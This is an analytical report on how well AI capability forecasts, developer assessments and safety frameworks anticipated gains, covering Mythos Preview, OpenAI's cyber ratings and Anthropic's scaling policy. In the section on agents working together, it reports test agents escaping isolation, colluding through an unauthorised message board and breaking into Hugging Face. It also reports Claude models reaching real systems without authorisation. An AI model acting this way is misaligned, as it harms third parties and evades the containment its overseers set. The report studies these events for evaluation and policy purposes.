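Evidence from inside AI companies is also mixed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that OpenAI's data on its own research tasks contradict well-known forecasts. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike real projects. METR's November update supports part of this argument. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

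Naam's comparison shows that people should not read a benchmark trend as a forecast of useful work, though the trend may still have forecast the benchmark itself well. He also used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures.

Forecasts of test scores have therefore tended to be too low, but forecasts of practical effects have shown no clear direction of error. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory and underestimated AI sales, but one trial and one revenue question are too few to establish a rule. The laboratory result is more relevant to dangerous abilities. Hacking ability may track test scores more closely than laboratory performance does, because attacking a computer requires no manual skill.

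### What outsiders cannot see

Most of these forecasters had only public information. One participant in both early contests withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before its release. Others who answered it were forecasting a score that already existed.

In November 2026 METR published a study of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, based on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). It thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Its broader estimate of the acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times.

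The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration appears when the data include models Anthropic kept for internal use.

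The delay between internal use and release need not bias forecasts of public results. Suppose horizons double every four months and companies always release models four months late. Public models then have half the horizon of the best internal ones, both when outsiders make a forecast and when it is checked, so the two effects cancel. The delay matters if its length changes, or if outsiders are estimating what a company has internally now. Developers know more than outsiders, but they also have reasons to promote their products, and few publish numerical forecasts that anyone could check.

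### Which forecasts people remember

The MATH forecast is much better known than the one for adversarial CIFAR-10, although both came from the same contest. New benchmarks also make underestimates look worse than overestimates, because researchers tend to build tests that current models fail, so scores start near zero. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but as much as 87 points too low.

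A different problem with forecasts of dates is that overly cautious ones can be proved wrong sooner. Suppose that in 2025 two people forecast one ability each, and both say AI will acquire it in 2030. One ability arrives in 2026 and the other in 2034. By the end of 2026, the first forecast is known to be four years too late. The second is four years too early, but nobody will know it is wrong until after 2030. A list of errors compiled now therefore overrepresents forecasts that were too cautious, such as the virology and Olympiad forecasts.

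The same effect can distort studies of AI models as forecasters. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted scientific advances would come later than they did. But all of those advances had already happened, which would make even an unbiased forecaster look late.

A fairer count uses only questions set in advance for a fixed date. Across twelve such questions, forecasts were too low on eight, too high on two and about right on two. In Steinhardt's contest, they were too low on three of the four questions for June 2022, including one on recognising actions in videos, and too high on the other. The 2022 tournament covered MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and forecasts were too low on all three. In the AI Digest survey, they were too low on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and about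 right on two.

The forecasts did tend to be too low, but the twelve are not all separate evidence, because MATH and MMLU appear in both early contests. Six of the eight low forecasts were also made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On the four AI Digest benchmarks with percentage scores, the average forecast was still about 6.5 points too low, entirely because of Cybench and OSWorld.

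## Cases in which developers reported being surprised

Developers know much more about their unreleased models than outside forecasters do, but these models have surprised them too. Their accounts help explain how developers come to underestimate a model. Readers can tell how large the error was only if the company recorded a forecast before seeing the result, because people who already know a result are poor judges of what they would have predicted.

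### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a larger jump in ability than most earlier releases brought.

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before giving staff wide access to an early version in February. Because Anthropic compared the finished model with earlier models and trends, rather than with a score it had predicted, the case shows a departure from a trend, and probably surprise, but not a measured forecast error.

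Anthropic measured that departure with an adapted version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, to which it added many internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic used as the breakpoint.

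A ratio like this depends heavily on timing. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model arrives two months after the last one with a score 6 points higher. That is a rate of 36 points a year, or 2.4 times the old rate. If the company had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.2. Placing the break four months earlier also lowers the ratio, to about 1.5, because the gain is then 11 points in six months.

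The score was also uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model. Anthropic introduced this index with Mythos Preview, so the old trend was not a published forecast that later failed. The company recalculated the trend as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. That check is sensible, but Anthropic chose the method after it had the model.

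The closest thing to a forecast on record came from an outside body, AISI. In February 2026 it published the faster of its two trends for hacking tasks, with a doubling time of 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond that trend, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Since models from two companies beat the estimate, it was probably too low for the field as a whole and not just for Anthropic.

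Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. It kept the details secret, though outside reviewers received more. It admitted that its most direct evidence was the hardest to substantiate in public.

A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it should score above a line fitted to them, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3*. He also describes Naam's attempt to convert Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's public scale. On that scale, Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, but the best score across all companies had not risen any faster than before. Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. If Naam is right, a forecast based on the trend in Anthropic's own models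 would have been too low, while one based on the industry's trend would have been about right.

### How large the jump was

The size of the improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, depended on the test:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Different bugs in the Firefox browser turned into working attacks | 1 | 4 |
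| Key insights rediscovered in an unpublished research task | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Speed-up of a program (the "kernel" task), standard scaffold | 190 times | 399 times |

On the task in the last row, Opus 4.6 achieved a speed-up of 427 times in an experimental scaffold, more than Mythos Preview achieved in the standard one. On this task, then, a better scaffold increased the speed-up at least as much as a new generation of model did. Anthropic treats a speed-up of 200 times as equivalent to eight hours of expert work and 300 times as equivalent to 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.6 from just below the eight-hour mark to well past the 40-hour mark.

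In the Firefox test, almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better than before, so the original test had understated what Sonnet could do. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that Sonnet could identify the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it explored the other bugs more thoroughly.

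Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The Mythos Preview estimate is for the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier version had scored close to GPT-5.5, which led some people to conclude there had been no special jump.

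Most of those benchmarks measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also far better at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

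A comparison by the security firm XBOW gives more support for an improvement in finding flaws. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. If Opus 4.6 missed 50 flaws out of 100, Mythos Preview would miss 29 without the source code. This gain is substantial but much smaller than the gain in writing attacks. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which seems a fair summary of the public evidence.

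### Whether Anthropic trained the skill directly

Anthropic said at the launch that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these hacking skills, which it described as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The education company DeepLearning.AI went further in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, reporting that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's statement doesn't imply this, because a developer could include some security exercises in a large collection of programming exercises without aiming to produce a model that can break into a browser.

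Direct practice at hacking is a plausible alternative explanation. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an attack worked, there is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and developers had already built the tools for programming exercises. The largest gains were in hacking and the next largest in programming, which fits this explanation. But it is only an inference from the pattern of results, and it contradicts what Anthropic said about its training.

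The scores can't settle the question, because general improvements could produce the same pattern. Small gains on each step of a multi-step task can greatly increase the number of complete attacks, as described earlier. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the CyberGym score rose by about a quarter, while the number of complete attacks on ExploitGym rose tenfold.

If practice produced the hacking skill, Anthropic could have expected a jump in that skill, and competitors could probably get a similar one by training smaller models the same way. If general training produced it, a company can end up with a dangerous ability that nobody there set out to build, so it has to test for such abilities even when its staff have done no work on them.

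### When judgement replaces test scores

Anthropic wrote that, late in its evaluation, it had discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models. The system card describes two mistakes that could have had this effect. A software bug limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time even if they could handle a million, and a faulty grader marked some correct solutions to hacking puzzles as wrong. Anthropic fixed both, and rerunning the tests affected by the bug did not change its earlier decisions.

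Anthropic found it harder to decide whether Mythos Preview could dramatically speed up AI research. Its threshold is AI causing roughly two years of progress to happen in one. Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to show that models fell short of this, but Mythos Preview did too well on them for that. The remaining evidence was trends, which Anthropic called noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which it called subjective and not necessarily reliable. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

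In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on scaffolds. If those four were right, better scaffolds could have brought the model to that level without further training.

In a separate survey, technical staff said on average that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that a gain of that size would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly fortyfold.

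Anthropic's finding that the model was far from the threshold depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which no test of the model can measure. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to output raised to a power e. If doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain in output, e is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain raises the pace by only about 30%. If e were 0.4 instead, a fourfold gain would raise the pace by 74%, and less than a sixfold gain would double it.

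Later evidence is mixed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model's ability to speed up research was in line with current trends. But METR's November study of Anthropic, described in the previous section, found faster progress since October 2025, and METR thought AI had probably caused much of it. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April explanation, although the study also covers later models and METR had no decisive evidence.

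### OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings

OpenAI's ratings for hacking changed quickly in 2026, but the first change was not a surprise. In December 2025 the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. On 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first of its models to get that rating at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* presented the decision as a precaution.

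On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it rated the model Critical. OpenAI had said publicly that it expected rapid progress, but had not said how rapid. The December statement gave no date or probability for reaching Critical, so a forecast error cannot be calculated.

The seven months between the two ratings are also a poor measure of how fast the models improved, because the dates are when OpenAI decided on the ratings. If OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High three months before a model reached that level, the real interval was closer to four months. If an earlier model had reached High unnoticed, the interval was longer than seven months. A precautionary rating protects people if the company has underestimated a model, but it makes the company's record harder to use as evidence about forecasting.

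In April, the Romanian news site Mediafax reported in *Anthropic amână lansarea unui nou model AI considerat prea periculos pentru public* that Anthropic's experts expected models with abilities like Mythos Preview's to appear on the market within six to 18 months. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, just under five months later. If Astra is comparable, it arrived about a month before the earliest date in the forecast. This is a rough check at best, because the forecast range came without a probability and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

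### Many agents working together

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

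Capability tests usually measure one agent at a time. The formula for repeated attempts, given earlier, also assumes that each attempt starts from nothing. A group that shares what it learns can do much better than the formula predicts. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 5% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one in 8,000 chance of making all three. Among 60 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is under 1%. If the 60 agents pool their discoveries, the chance that the group has all three is about 87%.

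Real agents are unlikely to do quite this well, since copies of one model tend to make the same discoveries and the same mistakes. The incident also doesn't show how much the message board added, because there was no comparison group of agents without one. But it does show that testing agents singly can miss something important. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, which was an assumption about its test set-up, not a forecast of what they could do together.

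Developers can also miss evidence of abilities in their own records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

### A method nobody had tried

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had not yet worked out how much such models could gain from writing out intermediate steps before answering. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues got a later version of GPT-3 to write out these steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

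The weights were the same with and without the added words, so the 61-point gain on the first set is an elicitation gap. The later version had received more training than the 2020 model, so we can't infer from these figures how much the original GPT-3 would have gained. We also can't compare the figures with a forecast, because nobody had predicted how much an unknown method would add.

This gap differs from those caused by a tight budget or a poor scaffold, which a careful tester could have avoided. More time and money would have raised the chance that a developer's testers stumbled on the improvement in 2020, but the testers could still have missed it.

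### When progress disappoints

Developers can also overestimate progress. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. In January 2025 he had predicted that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. His prediction had a date but was too vague to score, because an agent may write code as well as such an engineer and still be unable to run a project for a month.

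His disappointment is compatible with the surprise at Mythos Preview, because he was talking about the progress of agents in general, while Mythos Preview's largest gains were in tasks with a clear test of success. Such disappointments are probably underreported, because a company has to explain why it is restricting an unexpectedly powerful model but can quietly delay or drop a weak one.

### Pressures on a developer's estimate

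Testing before a release has a deadline, which tends to lower scores. On the unpublished research task in the table above, outside testers had time for only a limited number of experiments. They gave this as one reason Mythos Preview missed the fifth insight, along with the model's poor judgement and overconfidence. In biology, Anthropic ran its trials with human participants on an earlier version of the model because these trials took longer than automated tests. It relied on the automated scores to argue that the two versions were about equally capable.

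There is less public evidence about the effect of small testing teams. The survey of 18 staff shows how limited effort can leave a question open. With Anthropic's previous model, fewer people called the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher after a discussion of what the question meant. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with the new model, but it didn't hold that discussion.

Developers also have a commercial interest in low results, since crossing a threshold can mean a delay or expensive safeguards. None of these cases shows a company deliberately lowering a score. A more likely problem is that staff check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. When employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. It acknowledged that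 following up only the positive claims introduced some bias, since rechecking reports of major contributions but not reports of failure can only lower the count of major contributions.

The wording of a threshold also leaves room for judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help expert-backed teams create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. It applied a narrower reading, requiring the model to provide something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text to match. The narrower reading may well be better, but Anthropic chose it while assessing a model that would have crossed the threshold on the literal reading.

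Developers also have the opposite incentive, to make a model look powerful, because this attracts customers, investors and attention. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating when it declared Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just hype, although the evidence was much stronger for writing attacks than for finding flaws. Restricting the model also cost Anthropic sales, which makes pure exaggeration less likely, although the company benefited from the publicity.

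The two incentives affect different claims, so one does not offset the other. A company gains from describing its model as a leap forward in a launch announcement, and also from finding in its safety assessment that the model is still below a threshold. Anthropic made both claims about Mythos Preview, and both may be true. Outsiders could check much of the first claim using public hacking benchmarks, but the second rested mainly on staff experience and on research details that Anthropic kept private.

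## What safety frameworks and laws say about gains still to come

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first company framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and regulators in California, New York and the EU have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy.

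These documents differ in what prompts a new test, how hard testers must try to get a model's best performance, whether the developer must allow for later enhancements, and what the developer must do when the evidence is unclear.

### Tests tied to compute and the calendar

The early frameworks set fixed intervals between tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and adopts a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements that come after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

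Anthropic also set a safety margin. Its tests had to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold. A model that passed could then increase fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

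An outsider with the right records could check whether a company had kept to such a timetable. The sixfold margin was much harder to check, because a developer has to estimate from a test score how far, in compute, a model is from the threshold, and Anthropic found that it couldn't do this with confidence. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, included on a page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

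Anthropic thought these lapses posed little risk, partly because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It said it might need quantitative predictions in future. The earlier evidence suggests that abilities sometimes jump, and a margin based on rough extrapolation would be least reliable during a jump, when developers most need it.

The review also found that one round of tests had finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month rule had pushed teams to test often instead of well. Testing less often is reasonable if the tests improve as a result, since a poor test can miss the same ability each time it is run.

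The same revision, version 2.0, dropped the sixfold margin and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research and scaling would change the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Anthropic did not define "sufficiently" as a number, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise margin.

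Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their fixed multiples of compute in 2025. Anthropic kept its fourfold and six-month rules until February 2026.

### The rules now

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, though it is working on changes. The table compares these with Google DeepMind's 2025 framework and with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

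| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new assessment | Every 3 to 6 months; also a significantly more capable release, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from an update, or a major change in how people can use a model | Regular tests of the most powerful models, and of any that may show an exceptional jump | Release; material changes in ability, tools or run-time compute; at least every 6 months for a company's most capable models |
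| How much elicitation | No stated minimum | Enough to approximate what a relevant attacker could get, with the best available scaffolds and few refusals | Scaffolds and other enhancements that users are likely to add | Enough to match realistic attackers and expected use |
| Later enhancements | No explicit allowance | Treats each result as a lower bound and reassesses as methods improve | Sets an alert level below the threshold, meant to give warning before the next tests | Requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements |
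| What happens under uncertainty | Executives weigh the evidence and publish their reasons | An internal safety group weighs the evidence and can ask for deeper tests | Can test more often or lower the alert level if progress speeds up | Requires the margin to allow for weak elicitation and for the accuracy of similar past assessments |

The EU Code deals most directly with the two gaps described at the start, because its margin has to cover both improvements made after the assessment and the possibility that testers didn't elicit the model's full capabilities. The reference to past accuracy is particularly useful, since a developer whose earlier models later beat their test scores by 20 tasks would need a larger margin than a developer whose models beat theirs by two. But the Code gives no formula for turning such a record into a margin, and a developer that hasn't kept a record can't follow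 the rule properly.

OpenAI accepts in its framework that later users may get better results from a model than its testers did. This fits the experiments with scaffolds and run-time compute, but test results that are only a lower bound don't show how much more capable the model could be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, notes that the framework does not describe its capability tests in detail.

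Anthropic's policy is the least specific about later enhancements. Its extra assessments apply when the company releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. Neither condition clearly covers a released model that outsiders have since improved with a better scaffold.

The regular reports would eventually cover such a model, but each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow up to six months later. If an outside team greatly improved Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, just after one of those dates, up to seven months could pass before Anthropic's rules required a report that accounted for the improvement. That report would have to include test results for Heron, but the policy does not expressly require new tests.

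One document may fill a gap in another. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents, and its obligations under the EU Code continue to apply. OpenAI also has a second document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies to models above the compute thresholds set by law, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and can go beyond what the law requires.

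OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses mainly on decisions to deploy a model, although it requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company concluded that training and internal testing needed more attention. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would go beyond the framework and revise it.

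In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument of the kind that companies must make in aviation and nuclear power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 18 November OpenAI confirmed the use of safety cases throughout training and accepted that they would slow releases. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full replacement for the 2025 framework.

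Moving the check into training would help with abilities that appear before anyone has planned a release, but less with improvements that outsiders make after the release.

### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to risk reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place before training or deploying it further, regardless of what other companies did.

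Version 3.0 replaced this system. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess what its models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, it said that lists of controls written years ahead had proved too rigid, and that it could not specify which tests would show that a future model had crossed a threshold. Second, it argued that the world might end up less safe if one company paused while less careful companies carried on. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

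Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own commitments. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry have safeguards strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detection and response.

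The promise to pause is now conditional too. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

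"Highly capable" here refers only to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help develop new biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so.

GovAI's analysts judged that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the change and how competitors responded. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

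The old rule gave some protection against underestimating a model, because it took some of the decision away from managers who had commercial reasons to think the model was safe. But it depended on tests showing that a model was far enough from a threshold, and Anthropic had already admitted that it could not measure that distance well. The new policy states this weakness more openly but relies more on the company's judgement.

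Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new version of its policy. The model's largest jump was in hacking, for which the policy has no separate threshold. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but according to a footnote in its system card, that decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Anthropic could therefore have skipped this significant precaution and still followed its policy.

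Unusually, the threshold for automated research partly depends on a forecast. One way for Anthropic to meet it is to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine. Twice that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81.

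A high forecast therefore makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose the fastest earlier rate of progress was 15 points a year on some index, and the new rate is 32. Progress has more than doubled if Anthropic had expected 15 points a year, but not if it had expected 20. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and acknowledges that it has been hard to state precisely. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

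### Treating a threshold as crossed

Developers also deal with inconclusive tests by treating a model as though it has crossed a threshold when they can't rule that out.

Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. For every earlier model, Anthropic had clearly ruled out significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical, biological or similar weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could give such help.

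OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk, despite having no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) notes that the company had warned of such a rating a month earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

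A precautionary rule reverses the burden of proof. Suppose Heron scores 32 on its test, the threshold is 50, and its developer thinks later enhancements could add 5 to 25 tasks. A rule that requires evidence of danger would leave the safeguards as they are, because 32 is below 50. A precautionary rule would strengthen them, because Heron could reach 57. The developer would only have to judge whether the gain could plausibly exceed 18 tasks, not predict its exact size.

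The weak point in this approach is that none of the three companies states how unlikely a dangerous ability must be before it counts as "ruled out". Two careful companies could therefore make different decisions from the same results. At a cut-off of 1%, a developer would apply strict safeguards to many models that did not need them, while at 20% it would sometimes release a dangerous model without them.

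The approach also works best when the next set of safeguards is ready, as Anthropic's ASL-3 measures were before it released Opus 4. The company's threshold for advanced AI research was a harder case. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As a partial precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one its policy required for models above the threshold.

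Precautionary safeguards can require substantial computing power. After OpenAI made its precautionary judgement about GPT-6 Astra, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it extended its monitoring to every internal use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. But the judgement came 25 days before the firm finding of Critical, so stronger protections were in place that much sooner.

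### What state laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The framework has to explain how the developer sets its thresholds and how it decides when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report.

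The law leaves most of the difficult choices to the developer, including how thoroughly to elicit a model's capabilities and what safety margin, if any, to use. If an outsider built a better scaffold for a model, the developer would probably not have to issue a new report, because it would not have modified the model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That total includes compute used for later fine-tuning but not run-time compute.

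The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes a legal risk if it claims to have ruled out an ability that its tests could not rule out. But the law does not require stronger safeguards when tests are inconclusive.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described bills then under discussion in Illinois and New York that would require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. Such audits can show whether a company tested when it had promised to, but they improve the tests only if the protocol sets a demanding standard.

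Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that lawmakers be able to revise thresholds over time, and replace the measure a threshold uses if it stops working. This is sensible advice for rules based on training compute, because those rules miss many of the gains described earlier, but it doesn't specify which measure should replace compute.

### A shared limit based on training loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a post for OpenAI that developers should agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. He called this measure log-perplexity, another name for the loss described earlier.

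He reasoned that capability tests stop being useful as models improve. It would make little sense to give most modern tests to GPT-2 or GPT-3, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests used for those models. Meanwhile, OpenAI has for years tracked loss on text kept out of training. The figures Pachocki released measure loss on the company's internal code. The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

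| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | A series of groundbreaking results |
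| Next expected level | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, not yet known |

These small differences in loss compound over longer passages. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability of a correct 20-token passage rises by a factor of e³, or about 20.

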